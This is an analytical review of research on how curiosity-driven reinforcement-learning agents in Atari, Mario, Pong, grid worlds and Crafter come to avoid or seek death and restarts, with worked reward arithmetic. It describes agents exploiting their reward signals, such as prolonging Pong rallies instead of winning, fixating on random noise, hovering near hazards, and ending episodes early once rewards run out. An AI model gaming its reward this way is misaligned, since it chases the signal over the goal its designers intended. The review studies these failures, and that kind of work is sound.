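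According to Burda and colleagues, the agent succeeds in Breakout because the pattern of remaining bricks becomes more complicated as bricks disappear, so the agent keeps finding something new. When it runs out of lives, the complete wall returns. The agent has seen that wall many times and can predict it well, so it gets more curiosity reward by staying alive.

The first step has some direct support. According to OpenAI, the bonus spikes early in training when the agent sees a new arrangement of bricks, and again when it first clears the level, after several hours. Similar support for the second step would require comparing the bonus just after a restart with the bonus just before the last life was lost.

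In Breakout, seeking new arrangements of bricks may be enough by itself to explain why a curious agent avoids dying. The agent can reach a new arrangement only by hitting the ball, and every hit also keeps the ball in play. An agent that lost nothing by restarting would still learn to return the ball, and would appear to avoid death just as strongly.

How the agent treats its separate lives could show whether the restart matters. Losing an early life leaves the bricks as they are, and only the loss of the last one brings back the complete wall. Suppose that a restart costs the agent 28.5, as in the earlier example with γ = 0.99, and that a life lasts 200 steps. Losing the last life at once, instead of 200 steps later, then costs

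$$28.5 \times (1 - 0.99^{200}) \approx 24.7.$$

Losing the life before it only brings the restart forward from 400 steps away to 200, which costs

$$28.5 \times (0.99^{200} - 0.99^{400}) \approx 3.3.$$

If the restart deters the agent, it should play far more carefully on its last life than on earlier ones, and more carefully with half the wall gone than with the wall complete. If it plays to break bricks, its care should depend much less on how many lives are left. Burda and colleagues plot the score for a whole game, which adds all the lives together, so these two patterns can't be distinguished from it.

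### Eleven levels of Mario

Burda and colleagues returned to *Super Mario Bros.* with a faster simulator, about a hundred times as much training as in 2017, and PPO as the learning algorithm. The new agent passed several levels, whereas the 2017 agent had not finished the first. When they raised the number of parallel games from 128 to 2,048, the agent discovered 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses without the score or the end-of-episode signal.

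The comparison between 128 and 2,048 games needs care because the graph shows progress against the number of updates to the network, and each update in the larger run used 16 times as many games. Burda and colleagues state that they make no claim about efficient use of experience. They conclude that a purely curious agent improves when the underlying learning algorithm becomes more stable.

This is stronger evidence for death avoidance than the 2017 result. An agent cannot get through several levels without surviving hundreds of chances to die, and the missing signal rules out the episodic mechanism. That leaves some form of the novelty explanation, which fits *Mario* unusually well because new scenery always lies ahead and the enemies stand in the way. OpenAI similarly argues that the details of a newly found area are impossible to predict, so the bonus lines up with the game's objective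 of moving forward.

It is less clear how much of the agent's care came from the restart. In the earlier example with γ = 0.99, the agent lost 28.5 by dying 100 steps from the start. At 300 steps, or about 20 seconds of play with one decision every four frames, the loss is 42.8, and it can never exceed 45, however far the agent has come. By this arithmetic, discounting gives an agent almost as much to lose in the second level as in the eleventh. If an agent's play became steadily more careful from level to level, something other than the restart would have to explain it.

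Burda and colleagues also tested whether practice on the first level helps on later ones. Agents with inverse-dynamics features carried their skill over to both other levels tested, while agents with random features carried it over only to the one that looked similar. As in 2017, at least part of what the agents learned was general. The tests again measured progress through the game, so they don't show whether dodging enemies was among the skills that carried over.

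### Long rallies in Pong

Nothing in *Pong* closely resembles death. The game is a simple version of table tennis, with a paddle on each side of the screen. When one side misses the ball, the other gets a point and play starts again. The match ends when either side reaches 21 points, so the game restarts whether the agent wins or loses.

Burda and colleagues found that as training went on, the agent's Pong matches became longer while its score levelled off. They conclude that it was maximising the number of bounces instead of the score. OpenAI describes the same tendency against the game's built-in opponent, where the agent "tried to prolong the game rather than win".

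In another experiment, the researchers replaced the built-in opponent with a second curious player. The two players shared the first layers of one network, with a separate output for each paddle, and the algorithm treated each pair of moves as a single action. The score is meaningless when the same agent plays both sides, so Burda and colleagues measured episode length. The rallies grew so long that they broke the emulator, the program that imitates the Atari console. After a certain number of steps, the emulator began cycling randomly through background colours and stopped responding to the agent's actions, which appears in the graph as a sudden jump.

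In Pong, one agent moved both paddles and learned from one bonus, so neither side had anything to gain from beating the other. The Next Web's *Researchers gave AI curiosity and it played video games all day* (2018) instead described two bots that researchers had "pitted" against each other and that gave up the match to see how many volleys they could manage together, which makes the result sound more surprising than it is.

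These long rallies have two possible explanations. The agent may avoid the end of the match because a new match begins with a familiar screen, or it may seek out bounces because they are hard to predict, which makes the match longer as a by-product.

The second reading does not depend on the match ending, as an invented example shows. Suppose the ball meets a paddle every 20 steps during a rally, and each of these bounces earns a bonus of 1. After a miss, the next bounce comes 80 steps later, because the game has to put a new ball into play. An agent that misses after every fifth bounce earns 5 in each 180 steps, while an agent that never misses earns 9, even if the match never ends or restarts. The agent that never misses also has no reason to win points, since a ball that gets past the opponent interrupts the bounces just as much as one that gets past the agent.

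Both readings therefore predict long matches and a flat score, and the published results report nothing else. But an agent that avoids the restart should take more care at 20–20, near the end of a match, than at 0–0, while one that seeks bounces should play the same way at both scores. A simpler test would be to remove the 21-point limit. If the rallies grew just as long in an endless match, the restart could not be the cause.

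A result from another of the 54 environments makes bounce-seeking the more likely explanation. Burda and colleagues changed a simulated-robot version of *Pong* to have one paddle and two balls. Even with no opponent to beat, the agent learned to intercept the balls and hit them when they came within reach. Hitting things seems to reward a forward-prediction agent whether or not it delays the end of a game. OpenAI says more generally that such agents tend to find interactions with new objects rewarding because the outcomes are hard to predict.

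The longest games in the two-paddle experiment are also hard to interpret because the emulator broke down and showed randomly changing colours. The colours were unpredictable, so they may have produced a bonus unrelated to bounces or restarts.

### Episode length as a count of deaths

Besides the scores, the appendix to the 2018 study plots mean episode length for eight Atari games and *Mario*. This is the most useful measurement of survival in either study. In a game that only death can end, an average episode of 1,000 steps means that the agent dies once every 1,000 steps. Episode length doesn't measure how often the agent dies in *Pong*, the only game whose curve Burda and colleagues discuss.

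A lower death rate does not show why agents die less. In *Breakout*, an agent that likes hitting bricks lives longer even if it has no fear of dying. The average also combines deaths near the start with deaths far into the game, so it cannot show whether agents became more careful as they got further into the game. Checking that would require knowing where each death occurred.

Burda and colleagues published recordings of play in all 54 environments. These show what an agent's dodging or returning the ball looks like, but they total only 32 megabytes, which is far too little to estimate how often an agent dies.

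The evidence that these agents learned to play is therefore stronger than the evidence that they avoid dying because of the restart. The scores and levels show that curiosity alone can produce play that requires survival, even when death doesn't cut off the return.

### Pure exploration in 2022

*BYOL-Explore* (Guo, Thakoor and colleagues, 2022), a later study, went back to cutting returns off at death. Its curious agent, from the AI laboratory DeepMind, has a network that predicts its own internal description of what the agent will see over the next several steps. The bonus is the prediction error, and the agent keeps only the part above a running average, so a thoroughly familiar step earns nothing.

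Most of their experiments combined this bonus with the game score, but they also ran the agent on curiosity alone in ten Atari games that are especially hard to explore. In *Montezuma's Revenge* it explored more than 20 rooms on average over three runs. Guo and colleagues give 17 rooms as the best published result for random network distillation.

Its scores also passed the human average in three of the ten games, although it never received the score. It reached 10,965 points in *Alien*, against a human average of 7,128, and 5,147 in *Montezuma's Revenge*, against 4,753. In *Q\*bert*, where the player hops around a pyramid and must avoid enemies and the edge, it reached about 200,000, against 13,455. Agents with the two older bonuses, random network distillation and the one from 2017, did not pass the human average in any of the ten games. However, the new agent scored lower than both of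 them in *Gravitar* and *Venture*. All these figures are the best average each agent reached during training, so they overstate how well an agent does if it learns a skill and then loses it.

High scores in *Alien* and *Q\*bert* are hard to get without staying alive, so these scores are further evidence that an agent can learn to survive when curiosity is its only reward. They do not support the restart explanation, because the episodic return favoured survival whatever the restart was like. Guo and colleagues measured rooms and scores but, like the two earlier studies, gave no separate count of deaths.

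Guo and colleagues regard the episodic return as a handicap for exploration, because an agent whose return continues through death is "less risk-averse". This agrees with the comparison in the original work on random network distillation, which used the same game. When Guo and colleagues rebuilt that method with an episodic return, their version visited fewer rooms, as they expected. But it matched the published figure once they gave it a recurrent policy, a network that carries information forward from earlier screens. Since a change to the network was enough to make up for the handicap, a difference in room counts between two laboratories is weak evidence of how averse the agents were to dying.

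## When curiosity draws agents towards danger

The bonus an agent receives from moment to moment is a better guide to how it treats danger than room counts, which reveal little about it. In one recorded game of *Montezuma's Revenge*, the bonus jumped on several occasions when the agent lost a life.

Burda and colleagues plotted the random-network bonus over the first game in which their agent picked up a torch. On the way, the agent passed through 17 rooms, opened two doors and collected gems, keys, a sword and an amulet. Of the spikes numbered on the plot, four coincide with the loss of a life, eight with a narrow escape from an enemy and three with getting past a difficult obstacle. A large spike at the end came from handling the torch for the first time. The smaller spikes mark rare events that the agent had experienced before.

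This bonus depends only on what is on the screen, so a spike when a life is lost means the screen looked unlike most of what the agent had seen. That may just be because the character spends very few frames dying. Losing a life is not the same as a game over, so the plot is weak evidence about what an agent earns from a game over.

A bonus on the fatal step offsets some of the later bonuses an agent loses by dying, but it has to be very large to offset them all. In the earlier worked example, an agent whose game ended 100 steps from the start lost 28.5 in later bonuses. A single spike would have to be nearly 60 times the ordinary bonus for new territory to make up for that loss. If the game ended ten steps from the start, a spike just under ten times the ordinary bonus would be enough. An agent that loses a spare life loses even less, only 3.3 in the *Breakout* example. Spikes could therefore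 make an agent careless with its spare lives well before they were large enough to give it a reason to seek a game over.

### Dancing with skulls

Burda and colleagues noticed that when the agent has run out of easy points, it often plays with hazards. In *Montezuma's Revenge* it jumps back and forth over a moving skull, moves in between laser gates, and steps on and off disappearing bridges. They saw similar behaviour in *Pitfall!* and called it "dancing with skulls".

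This agent received the game score as well as a curiosity bonus. The researchers inferred from its value estimate for the score that the dancing began once it had collected all the points it could reliably get. Because a game over ended its chance of earning more points, the score discouraged dying while there were still points to get. After that, only the curiosity bonus guided the agent.

Burda and colleagues tentatively suggest that dangerous states attract the agent because they are hard to reach and therefore rare in its experience. The agent can stand on a safe ledge for thousands of steps, but a jump over a skull lasts a fraction of a second and kills the agent if it is badly timed. The predictor therefore trains on far more images of the ledge than of the jump, and its error on the jump stays higher.

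An invented example shows how strong the attraction can be. Suppose an agent receives a fixed bonus of 0.05 a step for standing on the ledge or walking through familiar rooms, and 0.3 a step for hopping over the skull. At γ = 0.99, standing still is worth 5. With an episodic return, hopping is worth more as long as the risk of a game over stays below about 5 per cent a step. With a non-episodic return, hopping is worth more at any level of risk, because after a game over the agent walks back through rooms that give the same bonus as the ledge.

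The agent can keep collecting the bonus only while it keeps jumping safely over the skull, so the reward that draws it to the hazard also trains it to survive there. An agent whose main aim was to stay alive would stay on the ledge, but this agent isn't trying to die either. Someone could cite a video of one successful jump as evidence of either caution or recklessness.

Burda and colleagues did not count how often the dancing agents died or report how long the habit lasted. If rarity fully explains the habit, it should fade as the predictor learns from more images of jumps. The default settings slow this down by training the predictor on only a quarter of the agent's experience.

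### The noisy-TV problem

Rare events become familiar with repetition, but an agent rewarded for errors in forward prediction can keep collecting a bonus from random events indefinitely. If a coin toss appears among the agent's features as 0 or 1, the best possible forecast is 0.5. The squared error is then 0.25 on every toss, even after the errors on learnable events have shrunk to nothing.

In their large-scale study, Burda and colleagues explain this in terms of *entropy*, a measure of how unpredictable an outcome is. If the bonus is surprisal, an agent with a perfect model still earns an average bonus equal to the entropy of the next outcome. A fair coin gives an average bonus of about 0.69 per toss (using natural logarithms), and a television that jumps among 30 equally likely channels gives about 3.4 per jump. The agent will therefore seek out the most random events it can find. Events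 that aren't truly random can have the same effect, because a model that is too simple, or that lacks some of the relevant information, will also keep making errors.

Researchers call this the *noisy-TV problem*, after a thought experiment about a television showing static. OpenAI compares the trapped agent to a gambler at a slot machine. One remedy is Schmidhuber's old proposal to reward the agent when its model improves, instead of when the model makes errors, since a model cannot improve at predicting a fair coin. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) treats this change as central to what machine curiosity should mean.

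Burda and colleagues hadn't noticed the problem in their large-scale experiments on games, so they built a test for it. The test was a 3-D maze of nine rooms, in which the agent started in the room furthest from the goal and received one point for reaching it. The agent could move forward, turn 15 degrees to either side or do nothing. Agents trained on the point alone never found the goal, while agents that also received a curiosity bonus typically learned to reach it every time. The researchers then added a television and an extra action that switched it to a random channel. This slowed learning drastically, though some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently with enough training. The point at the goal may have helped them to leave the television, and the experiment does not show what a purely curiosity-driven agent would have done.

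The problem later appeared in a real game to which no one had added a television. In the random-network paper, Burda and colleagues compared their bonus with one based on forward prediction, keeping everything else the same, including the reward for score. The forward-prediction agent averaged 400 points in *Montezuma's Revenge*, against 8,152 for the random-network agent and 2,497 for an agent with no bonus. At the end of training, the forward-prediction agent was going back and forth between two rooms.

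The cause was a feature called *sticky actions*. To stop agents from memorising a fixed sequence of moves, the emulator ignored the chosen action a quarter of the time and repeated the previous one. An agent at the edge of a room therefore couldn't predict whether its next step would take it into the next room. Suppose it crosses with a probability of 75 per cent. The best forecast then lies three quarters of the way from the current room's features to the next room's, and the average squared error is about 19 per cent of the squared distance between them. That distance is large because changing rooms replaces the whole picture, and more training doesn't reduce the error.

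Random network distillation avoids this trap because it doesn't predict the next screen. It gives almost no reward for familiar rooms, even when the move between them is unpredictable. OpenAI describes the method as immune to the noisy-TV problem. That seems right for randomness that keeps producing the same screens, but a television that kept showing unfamiliar pictures could presumably still hold the agent's attention.

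### When a death stays surprising

A game over also replaces the whole picture, so the same arithmetic applies to it. Suppose that an agent takes a step with a probability $p$ of dying, and that its forward model has learned the odds exactly. Survival leads to one known screen and death to the familiar start screen, and the squared distance between their features is $D^2$. The best forecast lies a fraction $p$ of the way from the first to the second. The bonus is then $p^2D^2$ if the agent survives and $(1-p)^2D^2$ if it dies, which averages

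$$p(1-p)\,D^2.$$

The table sets $D^2$ to 1.

| Chance of dying | Bonus if it survives | Bonus if it dies | Average bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| 25% | 0.06 | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 100% | – | 0 | 0 |

Once the model has learned that an action leads to certain death and a familiar restart, the agent earns no curiosity bonus for dying that way. The restart explanation assumes this case. When the agent can't predict whether it will die, the bonus lasts for as long as training continues, and its average is highest when the agent is equally likely to live or die. At those odds the agent earns the same bonus either way, so it is rewarded for taking the risk rather than for dying.

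Very rare deaths give the agent almost the maximum reward when they happen, but they happen so seldom that it has little reason to seek them. By this reasoning, an agent that becomes better at surviving will also find each of its remaining deaths more surprising.

Whether the agent risks a restart for a surprise depends on what else it could be doing. In new territory far from the start, the bonuses it would lose by restarting will usually outweigh the surprise. But if the game is thoroughly explored and the return is non-episodic, the agent loses nothing by restarting, and even a small lasting bonus could draw it back to a hazard repeatedly.

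All this assumes a forward-prediction bonus that covers the step from the fatal screen to the new game. A random-network agent has seen the start screen many thousands of times, so it earns almost nothing from returning to it, even when the timing is unexpected. A restart into a newly generated level would be hard to predict even if its timing were known, because the level is new. Burda and colleagues did not vary how predictable the deaths or restarts were, so their experiments do not test these consequences of the formula.

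Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025), in *From Curiosity to Competence*, come closer to a test, because they counted deaths. They built a small grid world containing walls, lava and ice. Touching lava ended the episode, and the agent could slip on ice, so it couldn't control where it ended up there. In their simpler set-up, the agent kept a table of what had followed each action and trained for 10,000 steps, with five runs for each kind of reward.

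One version of this agent received a reward for *information gain*, which is how much it expected the next observation to change its table. It explored the grid more thoroughly than any other version, but it often risked death because it kept trying to predict the ice perfectly, and it sometimes slid into the lava.

Mantiuk and colleagues report that, in practice, the information-gain reward often failed to separate uncertainty that experience could remove from randomness that it could not. In theory, it should not have this weakness, since an agent that has learned the odds of slipping has nothing more to learn from the ice. In another of their environments, which had randomly moving walls and nothing harmful, a more advanced agent with this kind of reward fixated on the walls and seldom reached the goal. The deaths in the lava were thus a side effect of attraction to noise. An agent can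 die often without being rewarded for dying, because the most unpredictable part of its world lies next to the most dangerous part.

### Learning about death by dying

Even when curiosity does teach an agent to avoid death, the agent learns this only after dying many times. Restarting becomes dull only because the agent has seen the opening so often. With the visit-count bonus, the start screen earns 1 in the first game and falls to 0.05, the rate for known territory in the worked example, only in the 400th, after 399 restarts. In the first few games, the opening is nearly as new as anything else, so the agent loses very little reward by dying.

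The agent also has to learn which actions are fatal, and PPO can do this only by comparing examples of fatal actions with safer ones. The *Mario* experiments suggest that some of this learning carries over to new hazards, but the agent must first have learned it from earlier ones. This is practical in a simulator, where an agent trained for more than 100,000 episodes can die thousands of times at the same skull and still have most of its episodes left.

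This way of learning fails when death is permanent. A robot that destroys itself on its first fall never gets the second attempt that would make the beginning familiar, and it gets no further training that could discourage the action that caused the fall. Several robots that share one policy could learn from the loss of one of them, as agents do in parallel copies of a game, but they would lose a robot for each lesson. Training in a simulator first doesn't fully solve the problem. An agent trained there with a non-episodic return has learned to value death as a restart in familiar surroundings, but a robot destroyed outside the simulator doesn't restart.

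In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) consider agents that are guaranteed, in any environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate, to eventually do as well as is possible from wherever they then find themselves. They prove that such an agent will, with probability 1, either be destroyed or be incapacitated, meaning that it loses the ability to bring about its own destruction. The theorem assumes that the environment never restarts and that no course of action leads to near-maximal reward for ever, a condition they name "No Heaven". Roughly, the agent can never rule out that trying something once more will open the way to perfect rewards, so it has to keep trying everything, including whatever would destroy it. The result concerns agents that explore to collect extrinsic reward, and it does not cover the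 Atari agents, which have no such guarantee. Cohen and colleagues see the result as a reason to give up the guarantee, and propose an agent that leaves its exploration to a trusted mentor.

### A fear signal learned from examples

An agent can also avoid learning by repeated death if it is told in advance what danger looks like. *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* (Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues, 2025) starts from the premise that death often gives an agent no direct feedback, because the episode ends without a penalty for the action that ended it. The paper's remedy is based on the way young animals learn fear from their parents without first being harmed themselves.

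Before training the agent, the researchers collect 38 short sequences in which it approaches the fatal boundary within three actions, and 38 in which it moves in other directions. A neural network with an external memory learns to tell the two kinds apart. During the agent's training, this network compares the agent's last few observations with the stored examples and estimates the probability that the agent is heading for danger. If the estimate exceeds a set threshold, the agent receives a penalty proportional to the estimate. Like a curiosity bonus, this penalty is an intrinsic reward, but it is negative and based on resemblance to known dangerous sequences rather than on novelty.

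The test was *Sidewalk*, a task in the 3-D simulator MiniWorld. The agent sees only part of its surroundings and has to reach a goal along a sidewalk. Leaving the sidewalk ends the episode without reward or penalty, and an episode lasts at most 150 steps. The study compares the fear signal with PPO alone and with an earlier fear method by some of the same researchers. The earlier method uses single images and applies its penalty without a threshold.

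In *Intrinsic Vicarious Conditioning for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with a revised method and 26 examples. The table shows the mean episode length in steps over five runs. The 2025 figures cover all 1,000 training episodes, and the 2026 figures cover the last 200.

| Training | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| PPO alone | 115.1 | 116.9 |
| PPO with the earlier fear method | 60.8 | 44.3 |
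| PPO with fear signal, threshold 0.25 | 128.7 | 126.4 |
| PPO with fear signal, threshold 0.60 | 135.4 | 142.2 |
| PPO with fear signal, threshold 0.95 | 108.0 | 133.8 |

With the middle threshold, agents lasted about 20 steps longer than with PPO alone in the first study and about 25 steps longer in the second. Episode length is a fairly clean measure of survival in this task because the agents almost never ended an episode by reaching the goal. The fear signal did not teach them the task, however. Their average extrinsic reward in the 2025 study was 0.001 or less, compared with 0.77 for a method that started from a known good policy.

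The best threshold is less clear than it may appear from the table. In the 2025 paper, Sanchez and colleagues expected the lowest threshold to give the longest episodes, and at one point they write that it did, but their episodes were longer on average with the middle threshold. In the follow-up, agents trained on the fear signal alone with the highest threshold averaged only 100 steps, because one or two of the five runs failed badly.

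Neither study includes a curiosity-driven agent, so we cannot tell whether fear protects an agent better than novelty does. PPO alone is a weak baseline. It received almost no reward of any kind in this task, so it had nothing from which to learn that leaving the sidewalk was bad. It still lasted about 117 steps, which Sanchez and colleagues attribute to the sidewalk being wide enough for an agent moving at random to stay on it for a while. A curiosity bonus would at least have given the agent some reward to lose by leaving the sidewalk.

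The earlier fear method cut survival by roughly half or more. It produced a small penalty on every step, which gave the agent an incentive to end the episode quickly by dying.

The follow-up found a similar reversal in a car-racing game that the researchers had altered so that touching the grass ended the run. Agents trained with PPO alone lasted 33 steps on average. Agents with a fear of driving off the road lasted only 18 to 25, while agents rewarded for resembling a car in the middle of the track lasted 81 to 88. The researchers attribute the reversal to a conflict between fear of the track's edge and the task of staying on the track. The incentive to escape the penalty by crashing may also have contributed, since two of the three versions lasted almost exactly as long as the agent with the earlier fear method.

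Sanchez and colleagues present their work as a step towards agents that have only one life. But their agents trained for many episodes and could leave the sidewalk in any of them, and someone first had to steer an agent towards the edge to produce the examples. With a robot, this could be done in a simulator or by stopping just short of the drop, but only if someone already knows where the drop is.

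## How the restart and the agent's memory change the effect

After a game over, an Atari game sends the agent back to the same opening. If curious agents avoid death because that opening is familiar, they should stop avoiding it when a restart leads somewhere new, or when the opening counts as novel again because the agent has forgotten it. Researchers have built systems of both kinds, but they did so to improve exploration, not to study survival, so most of the evidence is indirect.

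### When every restart is a new level

Many newer test environments draw a fresh map for every episode, so that an agent cannot succeed by memorising a route. This reverses the earlier worked example, in which new territory paid 0.5 a step and known territory 0.05. Suppose that γ is 0.99 and the agent has explored the whole of its current level. Carrying on is worth 5, while a new level is worth 50. With a non-episodic return, the cost of death is

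$$5 - 50 = -45,$$

so the agent gains 45 by dying. With an episodic return it still loses 5, because it never collects anything from the next level.

The agent can gain by dying even before it has seen everything. If the nearest unexplored part of the level is $k$ steps away through familiar rooms, dying gains it

$$45\,(1 - 0.99^k),$$

which is 4.3 for ten steps and 28.5 for a hundred. The agent lost exactly these amounts by dying in the original example, where it had to walk through familiar rooms after a restart. Here it has to walk through them if it stays alive.

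Burda and colleagues argue that the curiosity return should reflect all the novel states an agent could find, whether in one episode or across several. In generated levels, a fatal pit can be the shortest way to the next novel state, so an agent that died to reach that state would be doing what its designers asked.

The gain of 45 depends on the new level looking new to the agent, but a new map may contain only familiar things. *RIDE* (2020) tracked several bonuses during training in MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds, on generated levels made of connected rooms. The bonuses from visit counts, forward-prediction error and random network distillation all fell to very low values quite early. If new levels give a bonus of only 0.1 a step, a restart is worth 10 and the agent gains 5 by dying. The incentive to die should therefore be strongest early in training, when the agent has had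 the least time to learn to act on it.

*Go Beyond Imagination* (2023) instead attributes the weakness of lifelong bonuses in such environments to agents getting trapped around newly generated states. If that is right, each new level keeps some of its attraction, and so does dying, because it leads to a new level. The measurements in *RIDE* better support the explanation that the bonus fades, at least for MiniGrid.

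### What the memory counts as new

How familiar a new level seems also depends on which features the agent's memory records. Henaff, Jiang and Raileanu (2023), in *A Study of Global and Episodic Bonuses for Exploration in Contextual MDPs*, compared a *global* bonus, based on everything the agent has ever seen, with an *episodic* bonus, based only on the current episode. (An agent with an episodic bonus can have either an episodic or a non-episodic return.)

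One of their tasks came from MiniHack, a set of small tasks built on the dungeon game *NetHack*. The agent had to cross six rooms to a goal, and touching the lava walls ended the episode. Both bonuses were based on counts of visits to map positions, and the agent also received a reward for reaching the goal. The table gives the mean reward over five runs, where a value near 1 means the agent almost always reached the goal.

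| Number of different maps | Global bonus | Episodic bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.59 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.78 |
| Unlimited | 0.00 | 0.87 |

Henaff and colleagues attribute the zero reward to the moving goal. The agent exhausts the bonus in one part of the grid, and then has no reason to go back there when a later map puts the goal in it. It is unlikely that agents were entering the lava deliberately to get a new map. A global count for the top left corner carries over to the next map, so a new map looked about as familiar as the old one and the agent had little to gain from a restart. The reward does not show how many of the failed episodes ended in lava.

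When the researchers counted on-screen messages such as "The door opens!" instead of positions, the global bonus reached 0.99 with unlimited maps. Messages also carry over between maps, but in this case that helps, because the same messages signal progress on every map.

### Curious agents in Crafter

*Crafter*, a simplified two-dimensional relative of *Minecraft*, comes closer to the conditions under which dying should benefit a curiosity-driven agent. *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (Hafner, 2021) describes a game that generates a new world of 64 by 64 cells for every episode. The player has to find food and water, sleep safely and fight off monsters. An episode ends when the player's health reaches zero or after 10,000 steps. Hafner points out that an idle player starves in *Crafter* but could survive in many earlier environments.

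Hafner trained two kinds of agent there without extrinsic reward. One used random network distillation, and the other, Plan2Explore, sought experiences that would improve its model of the world. Both had non-episodic value functions, so in principle they could gain by leaving a world they had exhausted.

The random-network agents did poorly on Hafner's measure of performance, which gives one point per episode for each kind of achievement, such as collecting wood or defeating a zombie, and adjusts the total slightly for health. They averaged 0.7, with a large spread of about 1.3 in either direction. Plan2Explore and an agent acting at random both averaged 2.1, and human experts averaged 14.3. The health adjustment can account for at most 0.9 of the gap of 1.4 to random play, so the random-network agents must also have unlocked fewer achievements per episode. They could have died sooner or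 wandered about without collecting anything. Episode lengths would help to separate these explanations.

Later work in the same game has mostly focused on achievements and exploration. In *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration*, Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2025) trained 13 agents on each of two intrinsic rewards for a million steps and compared them with children and adults. Adults did better than these agents on all five exploration scores. One score, the share of the map visited per episode, falls if an agent dies early but also if it stays in one place.

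*Craftax* (2024), which introduced a much faster version of the game, tested curiosity bonuses added to the task reward. *Temporal Representations for Exploration* (2026) removed the task reward, and its agent unlocked more achievements than agents using three older bonuses. Advanced achievements take time, so the agent must have survived long enough to reach them, but it could have unlocked more by working faster rather than by living longer.

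There seems to be no published report of a purely curiosity-driven agent dying in order to reach a new level. The closest result comes from an agent trained on task reward instead of curiosity. *CrafterDojo* (2025) found that, without a penalty for dying, this agent ended its episodes early once it had no achievements left to unlock. The game rewards each achievement only once per episode, so an agent that has unlocked them all is in a similar position to a curious agent that has exhausted a level. The early endings are consistent with a non-episodic return, where the agent would gain by starting a new episode, and with an episodic return, where it would have little left to lose by dying.

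Some generated environments could not reveal such behaviour. The random mazes in *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability* (2018) changed their layout and textures every episode, but each episode lasted a fixed two minutes, so the agent could not start the next maze early. By contrast, in Habitat, a realistic simulator of indoor spaces, one of the agent's four actions ends the episode. Henaff and colleagues also trained agents there, without a task reward, and measured how much of each building an agent had seen. Counting how often each agent ended its own episode would show whether it sought or avoided restarts more directly than any count of accidents.

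### When the memory empties at each restart

A fixed opening can also become new again if the agent's novelty memory starts empty in every episode. Suppose the agent receives a reward of 0.5 per step for the 100 steps it takes to explore a level, and 0.05 per step after that. At γ = 0.99, exploring the level once and staying alive is worth about 33.5. With a non-episodic return, exploring the level, dying as soon as it is explored and repeating this indefinitely is worth 50.

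An agent that remembered states across episodes would soon gain little by dying to revisit them, because their novelty bonus would shrink. If its memory is emptied at each restart, it receives the full bonus every time. It can then collect the bonus near the start, die and repeat, which is the exploit that Burda and colleagues feared with the game score.

In *Deep Curiosity Search*, Stanton and Clune (2018) emptied the memory at the start of each new game so that the agent could earn a bonus again for places it had explored in earlier games. Suppose an agent explores a hallway with a locked door and finds the key elsewhere much later. A lifelong bonus for the hallway may be used up by then, leaving the agent no reason to go back and try the door.

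The program divides each room of an Atari game into tiles and reads the character's position from the game's memory. The agent receives a reward of 1 the first time it touches a tile in a game and 0 after that. The tiles reset only when the agent has lost all its lives, so losing a spare life does not make visited tiles rewarding again. The agent also sees a map of the tiles it has visited. Without some way to tell how much is left to explore, it could not compare staying alive with dying and starting again.

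In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agents reached a median score of 3,500 over 25 runs, and the best one explored 15 rooms. In *Seaquest*, the player steers a submarine around a single screen, and the agent had visited nearly every tile after about 700 frames, or 12 seconds. With a non-episodic return and no other reward, it would have earned more reward by dying soon afterwards and visiting the tiles again.

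That does not seem to have happened. The median score was 3,443 points, nearly double the 1,791 for the same algorithm without the bonus, and one run came close to 80,000. Stanton and Clune suggest that visiting the whole screen may have taught the agents to dodge enemies and surface for air, but say that this needs more work to verify.

However, the result is weak evidence against the prediction because all these agents also received the game score, so they could still lose points by dying long after the tiles had run out. Stanton and Clune do not say what happened to the return at game over. They used the default settings of a standard actor-critic program, and such programs usually cut the return off there, which would have removed any gain from restarting.

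### A maze with fatal walls

Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues (2020), in *Never Give Up*, combined the two kinds of memory. For each observation, their agent calculates a within-episode bonus, which is high if the observation differs from those already stored in the current episode. It then multiplies this by a lifelong factor α based on random network distillation:

$$r^i_t = r^{\text{episodic}}_t \cdot \min\{\max\{\alpha_t, 1\}, 5\}$$

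The factor can multiply the bonus by up to five for something the agent has rarely seen in all its training, but it never falls below 1. The agent therefore still receives the full within-episode bonus for the first room at the start of each game, even after entering that room thousands of times.

Suppose that bonus is 1 a step wherever the agent has not yet been in the current game, and rises to 5 in places it has never seen in any game. If returns continued through death, dying in one of these new places, 100 steps from the start, would lose the agent about 51 per cent of the value of carrying on. The loss in the original example was 57 per cent, so the lifelong factor would preserve most of the reason to survive. Without that factor, the opening and the new place would both give 1 a step, and the agent would lose nothing by dying.

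Badia and colleagues ran the most useful experiment on restarts in a maze of 21 by 21 squares, with no extrinsic reward. Stepping into a wall ended the episode and produced a new random maze. The walls changed colour at random on every step, so the agent almost never saw the same picture twice. They compared their own agent, which learned to ignore what it could not control, with a version that had untrained random features and an agent that used random network distillation.

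Their own agent learned to explore any maze thoroughly, following each branch as far as it could before turning back. The other two learned not to walk into walls, but they did not explore like this because they could earn a steady bonus by moving back and forth between two squares while the walls flickered.

A dull restart cannot explain that, because hitting a wall always started a new maze and the flickering colours supplied novelty wherever the agent was. For the two weaker agents, the set-up was close to the constant-bonus test, so with a non-episodic return they should have been roughly indifferent to hitting a wall.

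Badia and colleagues say the agents avoided walls because hitting one would limit their intrinsic reward. This makes sense only if the return stopped when the agent hit the wall. The training set-up also suggests this, since the stored sequences of experience never crossed from one episode into the next, although the paper does not explicitly state what value the algorithm gave to the end of an episode. The experiment therefore supports the episodic mechanism but does not test the restart explanation. Running the same maze with a return that continues into the next episode would test it directly.

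In *Breakout*, Badia and colleagues' agent still averaged 383 points without the game score, against 30.5 for a human player, and they attribute this to the agent learning to survive. But its within-episode memory was empty after each game over, so the complete wall of bricks earned the agent a bonus again. The wall's familiarity therefore gave this agent less reason to stay alive than it gave the one in the large-scale study.

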